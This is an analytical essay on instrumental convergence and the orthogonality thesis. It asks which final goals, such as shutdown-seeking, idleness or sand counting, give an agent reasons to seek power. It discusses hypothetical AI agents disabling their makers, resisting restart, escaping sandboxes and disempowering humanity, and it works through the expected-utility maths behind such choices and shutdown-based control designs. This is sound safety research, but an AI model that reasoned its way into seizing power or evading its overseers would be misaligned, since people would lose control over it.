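# Which final goals give an agent reasons to seek power, and whether the irrational ones are the dangerous ones

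## What does it mean for a goal to give an agent reasons to seek power?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as survival, resources and knowledge. Stephen Omohundro (2008) described "basic drives" that advanced AI systems would tend to show, and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its usual name and the wording that later writers quote. Much of the later discussion is about power, since these means all increase an agent's ability to influence what happens. The idea interests researchers who worry about advanced AI because, if it is right, an agent could come into conflict with people over power even if none of its goals were hostile.

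Some goals seem to give an agent no reason to seek power. Imagine two agents of equal intelligence. One wants only to shut down now. The other wants to count the grains of sand on a beach (Bostrom's example, set on the island of Boracay). The first appears to have no use for money, allies or a longer life, because it can flip its own switch. The sand counter has to stay in working order until it finishes, and it has to keep its access to the beach. It would do better with more sensors, and better still if nobody carried sand away. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is being shut down, partly because this avoids "some" dangerous dynamics of instrumental convergence, which leaves open whether others would remain. Whether the two agents differ as sharply as they seem to depends on what it takes for a goal to give an agent a reason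 to seek power.

### Goals, means and expected utility

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to achieve a final goal. For the sand counter, the tally is a final goal and a charged battery is an instrumental one. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical paper, calls an action instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental when it helps with a range of objectives.

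Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether through survival, resources, knowledge or influence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts it in terms of probabilities: an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Survival is the simplest illustration. A destroyed agent can affect nothing further, so the world unfolds in whatever way it would without that agent. A surviving agent can get roughly the same result by sitting still, and it has all its other options besides. (The "roughly" matters for the agent that wants to shut down, because sitting still is not the same as being off.)

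Instrumental rationality is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to whatever ends one has. This is close to what Bostrom means by "intelligence", and it is the sense in which the two agents above are equals. The usual model of a perfectly instrumentally rational agent is one that maximises expected utility. List the ways the world might turn out, give each a number for how well it satisfies the agent's goals, weight each number by its probability if the agent performs a given act, and add up:

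EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

Here D(W) is the degree to which outcome W satisfies the agent's desires, and P_A(W) is the probability of W on the supposition that the agent does A. Decision theorists disagree about how to understand that supposition, but they use the same formula. The agent picks the act with the highest total.

Suppose the sand counter values every counted grain equally. Working alone, it is certain to count 1 million grains before the tide comes in. It could instead try to get a second scanner. With probability 0.6 the attempt succeeds and it counts 3 million grains, and with probability 0.4 the attempt goes wrong and it counts none. Trying gives an expected total of 0.6 × 3 million, or 1.8 million grains. This is more than 1 million, so the agent tries. The other agent assigns a value of 1 to shutting down now and 0 to everything else, so getting a second scanner would be worth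 nothing to it even if the attempt were certain to succeed.

The sand counter values the scanner only for the grains it helps count, which shows that an agent can have a reason to seek power without craving it. Bostrom is wary of Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason. He remarks that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out tax returns, although most of them have good instrumental reasons to do it. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, similarly points out that everyone on a plane has a ticket, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that passengers must enjoy buying tickets. An agent can also fail to notice an instrumental reason it has. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to miss fewer of these reasons, so he thinks predictions based on instrumental convergence become more useful as intelligence rises.

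All this assumes that the agent has goals and maximises expected utility. Tarsney calls this assumption "undeniably" substantive, but notes that it restricts how an agent pursues its ends, not what those ends are.

### Bostrom's two theses

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent could have "more or less any" final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A brilliant agent could care only about decimals of pi. The qualifier "more or less" matters because Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The agent that wants to shut down now is similar to the second case, since it stops being intelligent once it succeeds. The thesis is only about what is logically possible. It does not imply that every goal is equally likely to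 occur or that engineers would find every goal equally easy to instil, and Bostrom notes the second point in a footnote.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

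Readers often remember a stronger thesis than this one, partly because Bostrom speaks of objectives useful for "almost any final goal" just before the official formulation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) attributes the "almost any" version to him. A million goals would be a wide range but could still be a small fraction of all possible goals. A discovery that most goals do not favour power would therefore refute the "almost any" version but not the official one.

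Under either wording, one harmless goal doesn't refute the convergence thesis. The agent that wants to shut down now is an intelligent agent with an odd goal, which illustrates the orthogonality thesis, and the convergence thesis leaves room for such exceptions. A commentary on Bostrom from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies notes that, apart from immediate self-destruction, most goals take time to achieve, so an agent does well to last until it has achieved them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, each is the more rational choice under infinitely many possible desires. This applies to grabbing power and leaving it alone, so exceptions are guaranteed. A critic of the convergence thesis therefore has to show that the exceptions are common, or that they include the goals agents will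 really have.

The hedges apply equally to the thesis's defenders. If an agent's goal is already known, statistics about other goals are irrelevant. Arbital, which is sympathetic to the thesis, gives the example of an oak tree that somebody treasures. Under most other sets of preferences, it might make sense to fell the tree for wood, but that has no bearing on what its owner will do.

### Useful, worth seeking, sought to a catastrophic degree

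Bostrom treats the fact that something would help an agent as "implying" that agents are likely to pursue it. Gallow objects to this inference. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. Even if power would be valuable to have, whether seeking it is the agent's best choice depends on the costs, risks and alternatives.

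The scanner example shows the gap. If the chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, a second scanner is as useful as before, since it would still triple the count. But the expected total from trying falls to 0.9 million, less than the 1 million the agent can have for certain, so an instrumentally rational agent stays where it is. Gallow complains that the phrase "will be incentivised" is used for both claims, so that people establish the easy one and then assume the other. The same warning appears on Arbital, from the other camp. A $20,000 ticket to San Francisco is better than staying at home, but that is no reason to buy it when a $400 ticket would also get you there.

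Some people have replied to Gallow that costs shrink as intelligence grows, so a superintelligent agent would go to the trouble where a human would not. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so claims about an agent's costs are claims about its desires, which we shouldn't guess at given the orthogonality thesis. His answer seems half right. Part of what makes the scanner unattractive in the revised case is the 70 per cent chance of failure, and a more capable agent would fail less often whatever it wanted. The rest of what makes the scanner unattractive does depend on the agent's goal. For example, if an agent wants a carton of milk delivered as soon as possible, every detour sets back that goal, however capable the agent is.

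The defenders have a better reply, which is that their claim covers acquiring resources in general rather than any particular way of doing it. Arbital concedes that there is usually a better strategy than a narrow one such as mining resources with pickaxes, but considers it unlikely that "don't acquire resources" is the best policy for most goals. That is plausible for goals that more matter and energy would always help achieve. But examples can't show how many goals are like that, because the question is about the whole space of possible goals.

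Defining the problem away doesn't help either. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without any downside, then power is valuable, but Gallow points out that birthday candles without any downside are valuable in the same sense, and nobody predicts that robots will seek candles. If "power" means having more options, the claim that power is valuable has some content but may sometimes be false, since more options take longer to consider and may cause resentment among those who have fewer.

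Even if seeking power is an agent's best choice, that doesn't settle how much power it would seek or at whose expense. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims. The first is that certain values would help agents achieve their goals, and the second is that agents would pursue those values. The third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, and so he pursues a form of power, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone seeks control of the world, partly because they expect to fail, but for most people also because the prospect doesn't appeal to them.

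The argument is strongest for agents that, like people, have many values that check each other. It is much weaker for the sand counter, which by stipulation cares about only one thing. Thorstad describes the kind of misalignment that a catastrophe would require. An agent might give far too little weight to the badness of disempowering people, or might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that badness. The sand counter gives the badness no weight at all. Thought experiments about single-goal agents therefore leave out the other values that restrain Thorstad at the bank, and much of the dispute is over whether real artificial agents would lack them too.

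The scope of the goal matters as well as the absence of scruples. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine that has to fetch coffee has a reason to survive, because it can't fetch coffee if it's dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that this reason lasts only as long as the errand, whereas goals of broad scope give an agent reasons to pursue instrumental goals on far larger scales of space and time. A goal about a single beach seems closer in scope to fetching coffee than to a goal about the whole cosmos, although Bostrom argues that even a goal with a fixed and modest target can lead an agent to use resources without limit.

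To harm others, the agent must also be able to get what it seeks. Tarsney defends a limited version of the convergence claim and is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, but lists several ways a superhuman agent's pursuit of power might end in disaster. People might lose control of their future, which could be catastrophic in itself. The agent might use its power to realise a final goal that ruins everything else, or its best way to gain power might be to kill or enslave those who could threaten it. A goal is dangerous, then, if it gives an agent reason to gain or keep power and a capable agent's pursuit of it would seriously harm others. A goal can easily meet the first condition without the second, as a shopkeeper's wish to earn a living does.

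### A goal in a situation

The sand counter went from seeking a scanner to leaving it alone because the odds changed, even though its goal stayed the same. Whether a goal favours power therefore depends on both the goal and the situation, which includes what the agent can do, what it believes, and who else is around. In a given situation, a final goal is "power-favouring" if it gives the agent reason to gain or keep power, and "power-undermining" if it gives the agent reason to give power up or not to seek it.

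Most of Bostrom's own qualifications are of this kind. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own knowledge. One that lacks efficient technology for gathering resources may find that gathering them isn't worth the effort, and one that arrives after its rivals have taken everything within reach may have nothing left to gather. Even the agent in the opening examples that wants to shut down can gain a reason to seek power, since it has no use for a key when the switch is within reach but needs one when the switch is behind a locked door.

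This dependence also limits what anyone can prove. Gallow assigns probabilities to all the desires an agent might have, but knows of no natural way to do the same for all the decisions it might face, so some of his results hold for every decision and others only for the one he specifies. Calling a goal power-favouring without specifying a situation is shorthand, and is fair only if the goal favours power in most of the situations the agent is likely to face.

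The discussion so far does not depend on whether a goal is sensible to have. Philosophers call an agent substantively irrational when it responds badly to the reasons there are. This fault can lie in the agent's ends, even if it chooses its means perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) contrasts this with structural irrationality, a conflict among an agent's own attitudes, such as intending an end while refusing the means it believes necessary. Some philosophers accept that ends can be criticized as bad responses to reasons but do not call this irrationality.

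Counting sand for its own sake and wanting to shut down for no further reason are both plausible candidates for irrational final goals, but only the sand-counting agent seems to have much use for power. Bostrom takes no stand on whether final goals can be irrational, since an agent like Derek Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care what he will suffer on future Tuesdays, might still plan as well as anyone else. That leaves open whether the irrational goals and the dangerous ones are the same, overlap, or have little to do with each other.

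## Which goals work against the agent's own power?

Some final goals, such as wanting to shut down, conflict with one of the usual means to power but not others. An agent might also want to do nothing, be stupid, stay ignorant of something, own nothing, or have different goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected his drives to appear in advanced AI systems "unless explicitly counteracted", and a designer could try to counteract one by giving the system a final goal that conflicts with it.

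| Final goal | Means to power it opposes | Means it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| To die | Survival | Knowledge, resources and influence until death |
| To do nothing | Action | Survival, and whatever intelligence and property the agent already has |
| To be stupid | Intelligence | Survival, resources, allies |
| To stay ignorant of a fact | Information about that fact | All other information, and every other means |
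| To own nothing | Resources | Survival, knowledge, influence over others |
| To have different goals | Goal preservation | Survival, intelligence, resources |

A goal can be compatible with a means, such as staying alive, without giving the agent any reason to pursue it. An agent whose only goal is to own nothing can give everything away today, and then it has no further use for a long life. If it also wants to understand mathematics, it has as much reason as any other mathematician to stay alive and keep learning.

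Gallow describes an agent similar to the one that wants to shut down now. It is superintelligent, its only goal is to kill itself, and it can do so immediately. Self-preservation would be irrational for this agent, but that conclusion depends on both its having no other goal and its being able to act immediately. If it also wanted to finish a novel, it might have reason to wait. If the opportunity were a week away, it might have reason to prevent anyone from removing it.

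An agent can also lack a reason to survive without wanting to die, for instance if it cares only about the next second. If a program does want to die, it matters whether it wants to end one copy of itself or all of them. Bostrom notes that a program able to make exact duplicates of itself need not care about preserving any particular copy. By the same logic, a program that wants only its present copy to end could be indifferent to whether its duplicates keep running.

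### Narrow goals and lookalikes

Wanting to stay ignorant is usually a narrow goal. In standard decision theory, the value of information is the difference between the outcome an agent can expect when deciding with it and without it. This is never negative, since the agent can always disregard what it has learned. Bostrom points out that the model assumes knowledge matters only as a means, which isn't true for an agent with a final goal of ignorance. Suppose a woman doesn't want to know whether she will develop an inherited disease. Knowing would improve her financial planning by 3 units, but she counts the knowledge itself as a loss of 5, so taking the test would leave her 2 units worse off. She has no similar reason to avoid other information, and she even has a reason to find out which relatives might accidentally reveal the result.

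Bostrom gives several reasons why a "singleton", his term for an agent with no serious rivals, might choose not to develop a technology. One is that it might have a final value that forbids some kinds of technological development. The other reasons are instrumental. The singleton might expect to have no use for the technology, expect it to take too many resources to develop, or have committed itself not to build it. A world government might also protect its power by avoiding a technology that would help rebels. An agent's refusal to develop a technology is therefore weak evidence about whether its final goals work against its power.

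It is similarly easy to mistake an instrumental reason for a wish to be stupid. A sea squirt larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom uses it to illustrate that intelligence has costs, which may not be worth paying once there is little left to think about. (He adds that one can sometimes observe something similar in academics who get tenure.)

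*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's claims, quotes the Puritan John Cotton, who believed that learning and wit make people more fit to act for Satan. It also mentions people who sacrifice cognitive ability for other pleasures or reject high-powered careers. These people are evidence against a drive to self-improvement in every intelligent agent, but not against Bostrom's claim, which is only about "many" agents. Cotton objected to learning because of what the learned would do with it, which is much less strange than wanting to be stupid for its own sake.

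### Losing the reason and losing the capacity

Some of these goals remove an agent's reason to seek power without reducing the power it already has. An agent that wants to do nothing may be rich and intelligent but have no use for either, and if it were given a new goal, it would be as capable as ever. The same is true of an agent that wants to stay ignorant of one fact, apart from whatever it could have done with that fact. An agent that wants to own nothing is an intermediate case, because it gives up its property but keeps the skills and contacts with which it could acquire more.

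Death and stupidity are different because an agent that achieves either loses the capacity to do much else. Once it has made itself stupid, it can't carry out elaborate plans even if it later wants something ambitious. Someone who fears powerful agents might therefore prefer an agent that wants to be stupid to one that wants to do nothing.

A goal that would eventually destroy an agent's power can still give it a temporary reason to use that power. The agent needs some capacity to achieve the goal, and may need a lot if the goal is hard. A mind that wants to remove its own intelligence may first have to understand its own workings very well, whereas an agent that wants to do nothing doesn't need to. How much power the agent would use depends heavily on how the goal is worded.

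Bostrom's caveat about the mind with an urgent desire to be stupid also has conditions. He makes it about minds that can modify themselves. A mind with no access to its own workings could want to be stupid and still remain intelligent. The urgency matters too, because an agent with only a mild desire to be stupid might keep its intelligence to pursue goals it cared about more.

### When changing the goal is the best way to achieve it

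Wanting to have different goals is unusual because it doesn't reduce the agent's power. After the change, the agent keeps its intelligence, property and allies but uses them for another goal. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by compassion. An agent that wanted to become a sand counter instead might start seeking power only after the change. Goal preservation is a means to power only relative to the present goal, which loses its influence when the agent starts to want something else.

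Agents usually have a strong reason to keep their goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives the example of a machine that wants to maximise the number of paperclips and wonders whether to value ecosystems instead. Since it still has its original goal, it compares the two options by how many paperclips each would produce, and so it normally sticks with paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström replied that if it did, its real goal must have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier by some more fundamental measure.

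Gallow describes a case in which this reason disappears, even though the agent's goal isn't about what goals it has. An agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons. Pushing the left button gives it the sole goal of pushing the right button as many times as possible. Pushing the right button gives it the sole goal of pushing the left button as many times as possible. The agent currently has the second goal. To keep it permanently, the agent would have to push the right button every time, and would never push the left one. Gallow concludes that the best way for the agent to achieve its goal is to change it.

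A small calculation mostly supports him. Suppose that three pushes remain and that the agent can't bind its future self to a plan. If it pushes the left button first, it gets two left pushes in total: that one, and one more in the next two rounds, when it acts on its new desires. If it pushes the right button first, it keeps its goal but gets only one left push in the remaining two rounds. With four pushes remaining, it gets two left pushes either way, so it could keep its goal for one round without losing any left pushes. However many rounds remain, it never gets more left pushes by keeping its goal. If it could bind itself in advance to push left every time, every push would be a left push, and its goal would change at the first one.

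The two buttons are contrived, but threats can have the same effect. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which cares about ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and gives it an ultimatum. If it refuses to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the kidnapper will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. Preserving itself and preserving its goal are both among Bostrom's convergent means, but here the maximiser can't do both, so it chooses the one that leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal.

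Häggström says this verdict holds under causal and evidential decision theory, the two classical theories of rational choice. It seems not to hold under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach developed partly to make agents immune to such blackmail.

In most of Bostrom's own exceptions to goal preservation, an agent can have reason to change its goals without starting with a peculiar one. An agent whose goals are visible to others might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it. An agent might also change a goal because others want it to, or delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever matter. Omohundro also allows for "exceptional systems" that will want to modify their utility functions, although he expects almost all systems to protect theirs.

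Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and he doesn't think his buttons show that it is generally a mistake. An agent that keeps its current desires can later pick the option they favour most, but if it adopts new desires, it will pick whatever those favour. The buttons are an exception only because each push is itself what the agent wants.

### Contradictory or only unstable?

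A goal is contradictory only if no possible state of the world would satisfy it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The goals in the table above are not contradictory, because each could be satisfied. An agent can be dead, idle, stupid or without property, and it can want at noon to have different goals by one o'clock. (It would be contradictory to want to have none of one's current goals right now, but nobody needs to interpret the wish that way.) In the podcast episode *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), Häggström and his host discuss self-referential goals and incoherent goals as separate problems, which seems right.

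An agent can have a contradictory goal, and that goal can give it a reason to seek power as long as the agent isn't sure the goal is contradictory. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants to disprove modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q", within classical logic. The agent would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which Armstrong says mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. If it were certain of failure, every act would have the same expected utility, so the goal would give it no reason to choose one act over another. But if it thought there was even a small chance of success, it would have a reason to get more time and computing power.

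"Unstable" is a better word, but it fits only half of the goals in the table. The goals of dying, being stupid and having different goals are unstable because achieving them removes the agent, its intelligence and the original goal, respectively. An agent can do nothing, own nothing or stay ignorant of a fact without losing any of these. A hermit, for example, can own nothing for fifty years and remain just as intelligent and just as committed to owning nothing.

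### Does self-reference refute the orthogonality thesis?

The unstable goals make some people doubt that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists "self-referential contradictions" among four possible weaknesses of Omohundro and Bostrom's combined theory. The theory claims that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If this includes goals about intelligence, a superintelligent agent could have the overriding goal of being no cleverer than a mouse. But if it can modify itself and pursues that goal competently, it will soon be no cleverer than a mouse. Great intelligence, the ability to self-modify and this goal therefore can't coexist for long, which is a counterexample to the claim that every combination is possible.

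The argument works against that claim, which the thesis's main defenders don't make. Armstrong, whose paper argues for orthogonality, says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". His counterexamples include agents that want to be much less efficient, agents that want to impress people who want them to be less efficient, and an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. A Gödel statement is, roughly, a truth that a given consistent reasoner can't prove, so this agent's target would change every time it became more intelligent. Armstrong excludes from the thesis all goals that refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down.

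Even critics read Bostrom's thesis as allowing such exceptions. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI equivocates between two notions of intelligence. But they take the words "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis to cover paradoxes, such as goals that imply reducing one's intelligence, and not ethical limits. This seems the natural reading, since Bostrom himself mentions the mind that wants to be stupid. If ethical limits were included, the thesis would no longer imply that a very intelligent agent could have terrible goals, which is its main point.

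Arbital also concedes that orthogonality is "not literally, absolutely universal", but draws the line elsewhere. It excepts goals that require a particular way of thinking and not just a result, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. No number of paperclips would satisfy that goal, since it is about why the agent makes them. It is less clear whether the wish to be stupid falls under this exception. Being stupid is a result, and an easy one to bring about for an agent that can delete parts of itself, but it is also a change to the machinery the agent uses to bring it about.

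The distinction matters more for Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis than for its weak form. The weak form says only that some possible agent pursues the goal. That is true of an agent that wants to be stupid, even if it stays clever for only a minute. The strong form says that pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it, and that the agent needs no special defects. Arbital says it would count against the thesis if some goals proved especially hard for agents to keep pursuing. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, challenges the strong form on these grounds. It argues that an AI whose goals are partly visible to others might modify them to influence how others treat it, and that in highly competitive environments such AIs might end up with nearly the same goals. The paper adds that its analysis does not weaken the arguments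 about the risks of AI.

Armstrong avoids this by claiming only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist, not that intelligence and goals vary freely over time. He accepts that an agent that wants to be less efficient could start out at any level of intelligence, but he finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent with such a goal. But it might have acquired the goal after it became intelligent, as happens to the agent with the two buttons.

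The LessWrong post *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that the exception is much larger than Armstrong thinks. According to the post, a powerful AI that tries to reshape the physical world is an important part of that world, so its model of the world has to include itself. The AI must also value keeping this model accurate, because otherwise it might alter the model to make it show success without changing anything outside. If so, every powerful agent in the real world would need a goal that refers to its own intelligence, and the orthogonality thesis would apply to none of them.

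The replies below the post are persuasive. One commenter notes that an accurate model can be an instrumental goal, since it helps with nearly anything else an agent wants. Another distinguishes between wanting real paperclips and wanting a high reading on a paperclip counter. An agent that wants real paperclips can use its present, undamaged model to predict that tampering with that model would produce very few of them, so it doesn't tamper. The post seems to confuse beliefs about oneself with goals about oneself. The sand counter has to know where its own sensors are, but it wants a count of the sand.

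Self-referential goals therefore narrow the orthogonality thesis only slightly. Even the goal of stupidity is a problem for the thesis only when an agent wants to be stupid itself. A second agent could want the first to be stupid, and could keep that goal indefinitely at any level of intelligence. Häggström calls the criticisms in his 2018 paper "far from conclusive", and three years later he was still defending the argument for existential risk that rests on orthogonality.

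Armstrong's exclusion does not reliably sort goals by their effect on power, though. It removes the goal of being much more intelligent, which presumably favours power, as well as the goal of being much less intelligent. The restricted thesis still allows the goal of shutting down, which need not refer to intelligence, even though achieving it would end the agent's intelligence rather than just reduce it.

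## Can an agent that wants to be shut down or to do nothing still seek power?

An agent that wants to be shut down may still have reason to seek power, depending on exactly what it wants. It might want to stop now, never to run again, or for nothing like itself to exist. If it only wants to stop now and can reach its own switch, it seems to have no use for power. But one reader of an online draft of Goldstein and Robinson's paper noticed that an agent that cared about what happened after someone turned it back on might try to control both the off-switch and the on-switch, or destroy itself so thoroughly that nobody could revive it.

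Small changes in wording matter just as much for the wish to do nothing or to own nothing. In the table, each goal is the agent's only final goal, and the agent plans well.

| Final goal | What the agent has reason to do | Use for power |
|---|---|---|
| I stop now | Flip its own switch | None, unless something blocks the switch |
| I am never restarted | Destroy its backups and disable anyone who could restart it, then stop | Considerable until it stops |
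| Nothing like me ever exists | Destroy its copies and prevent anyone from building similar agents | Very great, with no obvious end |
| I perform no act | Nothing | None, since every way of seeking power is an act |
| Nothing disturbs my rest | Control or remove whatever might disturb it | Considerable for as long as it rests |
| I own nothing | Give its property away and refuse gifts | Little |
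| Nobody owns anything | Abolish property everywhere and stop it from returning | Very great, since it needs control over everyone |

An agent that wants to stop now doesn't care whether its makers restart it tomorrow. An agent that wants never to run again has to deal with its makers, its backups and anyone who might later find those backups, and it has to do so before it stops, because it can do nothing afterwards. An even broader goal is that nothing like the agent ever exists. Taken literally, this goal has already failed, since the agent exists, so suppose the agent wants there to be as few agents like itself as possible. It would then have reason to keep running for as long as it was preventing more such agents than it added by existing.

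An agent that wants to perform no act seems safer, but a lot depends on whether it counts only present acts or all the acts of its lifetime. Suppose its keepers will wake it tomorrow and make it act ten times, and it could prevent this with three acts today. If it only wants not to act now, it does nothing to stop them. If it wants to perform as few acts as possible over its lifetime, it acts three times today to avoid ten acts tomorrow. An agent that wants undisturbed rest might also do nothing at first, but noise, visitors and power cuts would all disturb it, so it has reason to control whatever could cause them.

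An agent that wants to own nothing can achieve its goal by giving everything away. But an agent that wants nobody to own anything also has to dispossess everyone else, and it may have reason to hold a great deal of property for a while to do so.

The same words can lead to different behaviour if the agent has unusual beliefs about what "I" refers to. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that considers itself identical with all its copies, or with all similar systems. Such an AI might try to destroy the world to make sure every part of "itself" had shut down for good. Another reader of their draft asked what it would mean for an agent built on a language model to shut "itself" down, when the agent consists of many brief computations and copies of the model may be on several machines.

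Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, asks whether an AI's goal should be to press a shutdown button or to be off. If it wants to press the button, it might find a way to do so without shutting down, then gather resources to make sure it really has pressed it. If it wants to be off, it might do this in a terrible way, such as by blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the AI wants to shut itself down by pressing the button. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another problem, in which an agent comes to value the steps towards its goal for their own sake. If its designers want it to shut down, and it learns to find each step towards shutdown rewarding, it may stay on so that it can keep taking those steps.

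### When is it worth disabling the makers first?

Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to being off permanently and 0 to any outcome in which it runs again. If it shuts down now, it has a 90 per cent chance of staying off. If it disables its makers first, the chance rises to 99 per cent. If the delay doesn't lower the value of staying off, the expected values are 0.90 and 0.99, so the agent disables its makers.

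Now let c be the cost of the delay on the same scale. Disabling the makers first is worth 0.99 − c, and stopping at once is worth 0.90. Stopping at once is the better choice if:

0.99 − c < 0.90, or c > 0.09

The agent therefore stops at once only if the delay takes away more than 9 per cent of the value it places on permanent shutdown. Suppose permanent shutdown loses 1 per cent of its remaining value for each day the agent waits. If disabling the makers takes nine days, the plan is worth 0.99 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.904, and the agent goes ahead. At ten days the plan's value falls to about 0.895, so the agent stops at once.

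The plan might also fail. Let q be the probability that the makers catch the agent and keep it running forever. Ignoring delay, the plan is worth (1 − q) × 0.99, which is less than 0.90 if q exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Goldstein and Robinson rely on this kind of trade-off. They accept that an AI might want to disempower humanity before trying to shut down, in case a first attempt failed and people prevented a second. But they think the AI would do better to make a reasonable attempt at shutdown straight away, because people might block it if it tried to disempower them.

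That seems right for an agent that its makers could easily stop. It is less reassuring for a very capable agent, because q falls as the agent gets better at avoiding capture, while a small chance of a restart might remain. Goldstein and Robinson add that people who noticed the attempt could let the AI shut down instead of fighting it. This would satisfy an agent that only wants to stop, but it makes the attempt less risky for an agent that wants to stay off. If the agent gets its original 90 per cent chance when it fails and 99 per cent when it succeeds, only the delay counts against trying.

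An agent that wants to shut down immediately has no reason to disable its makers first, because doing so would not help it shut down and the delay would defeat its goal.

### Why build an agent that wants to shut down?

An AI that shut down as soon as someone switched it on would be useless. Goldstein and Robinson therefore propose an "unfriendly environment", which keeps the AI from shutting down until it has either done enough useful work or developed a dangerous capability. If its designers are worried about hacking, for instance, they could put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer to open the safe in exchange for completed tasks. The AI would have to do the tasks as long as it couldn't hack the lock. Its goal would also act as a tripwire, because if it learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off.

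They also think shutdown is easier to specify than most goals people would like an AI to have. Nobody knows how to define human flourishing precisely, but a designer could define shutdown as computing activity falling below some threshold, and could reward an AI in training whenever it pressed a shutdown button. They admit that training might still produce the wrong goal. For example, an AI might learn to want as many shutdowns as possible, which would give it a reason to make sure someone kept turning it back on.

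Goldstein and Robinson's main argument about power concerns "entrenchment", in which an agent goes to extremes to make sure of a goal it has probably already achieved. Suppose an AI wants at least a thousand paperclips, maximises expected utility, and never becomes completely certain of anything that could have been otherwise. After making a million paperclips, it might be 99.999 per cent sure that it has made a thousand, but it can still raise that probability by making or checking more. An AI that has shut down can't do anything further, so any entrenchment has to happen beforehand. Drawing on Descartes's *cogito*, they add that an AI might falsely believe that it has made a thousand paperclips, but perhaps couldn't falsely believe that it had ceased to exist.

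This works well for the goal of stopping but less well for the goal of staying off, because the agent can't know in advance what will happen after it stops. The paperclip maker can correct a mistake later, but the agent that wants to stay off has to take all its precautions while it is still running. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an agent seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench itself than one seeking temporary shutdown, which might set up cyber defences to protect itself while "asleep". But if a restart is possible, wanting the shutdown to be permanent is itself a reason to entrench.

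Conitzer tries to design around these problems. His AI has shutdown as its primary goal and a useful task as its secondary goal, and it runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The designers make the inner sandbox just weak enough that any AI with worrying capabilities can break out and reach a simple, fast shutdown button. They make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. If they are worried about an AI getting free access to the internet, they can set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as it visits.

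The design depends on the AI being able to shut itself down quickly, before it can do anything worse. Conitzer accepts that an agent seeking shutdown may gather power while it can't shut itself down, possibly so that it can. It might also build other AIs to check that it had really shut down. If its designers had trained it to complete every objective it received, it might postpone shutdown until it had finished its secondary task, perhaps making major changes to the world in the process.

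Conitzer also describes a problem that depends on the AI's decision theory. Suppose there are many similar AIs, and each wants only to shut itself down. Under evidential decision theory, an AI might help the others shut down, because its doing so is evidence that they will help it. The same may be true under functional decision theory, but not under causal decision theory, since helping the others doesn't cause them to help. An AI that wants only to shut itself down could therefore have reason to interfere with other systems. Conitzer suggests that changing the goal to "to shut yourself down without outside help from other AIs" might be enough to prevent this.

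### Provoking people into pulling the plug

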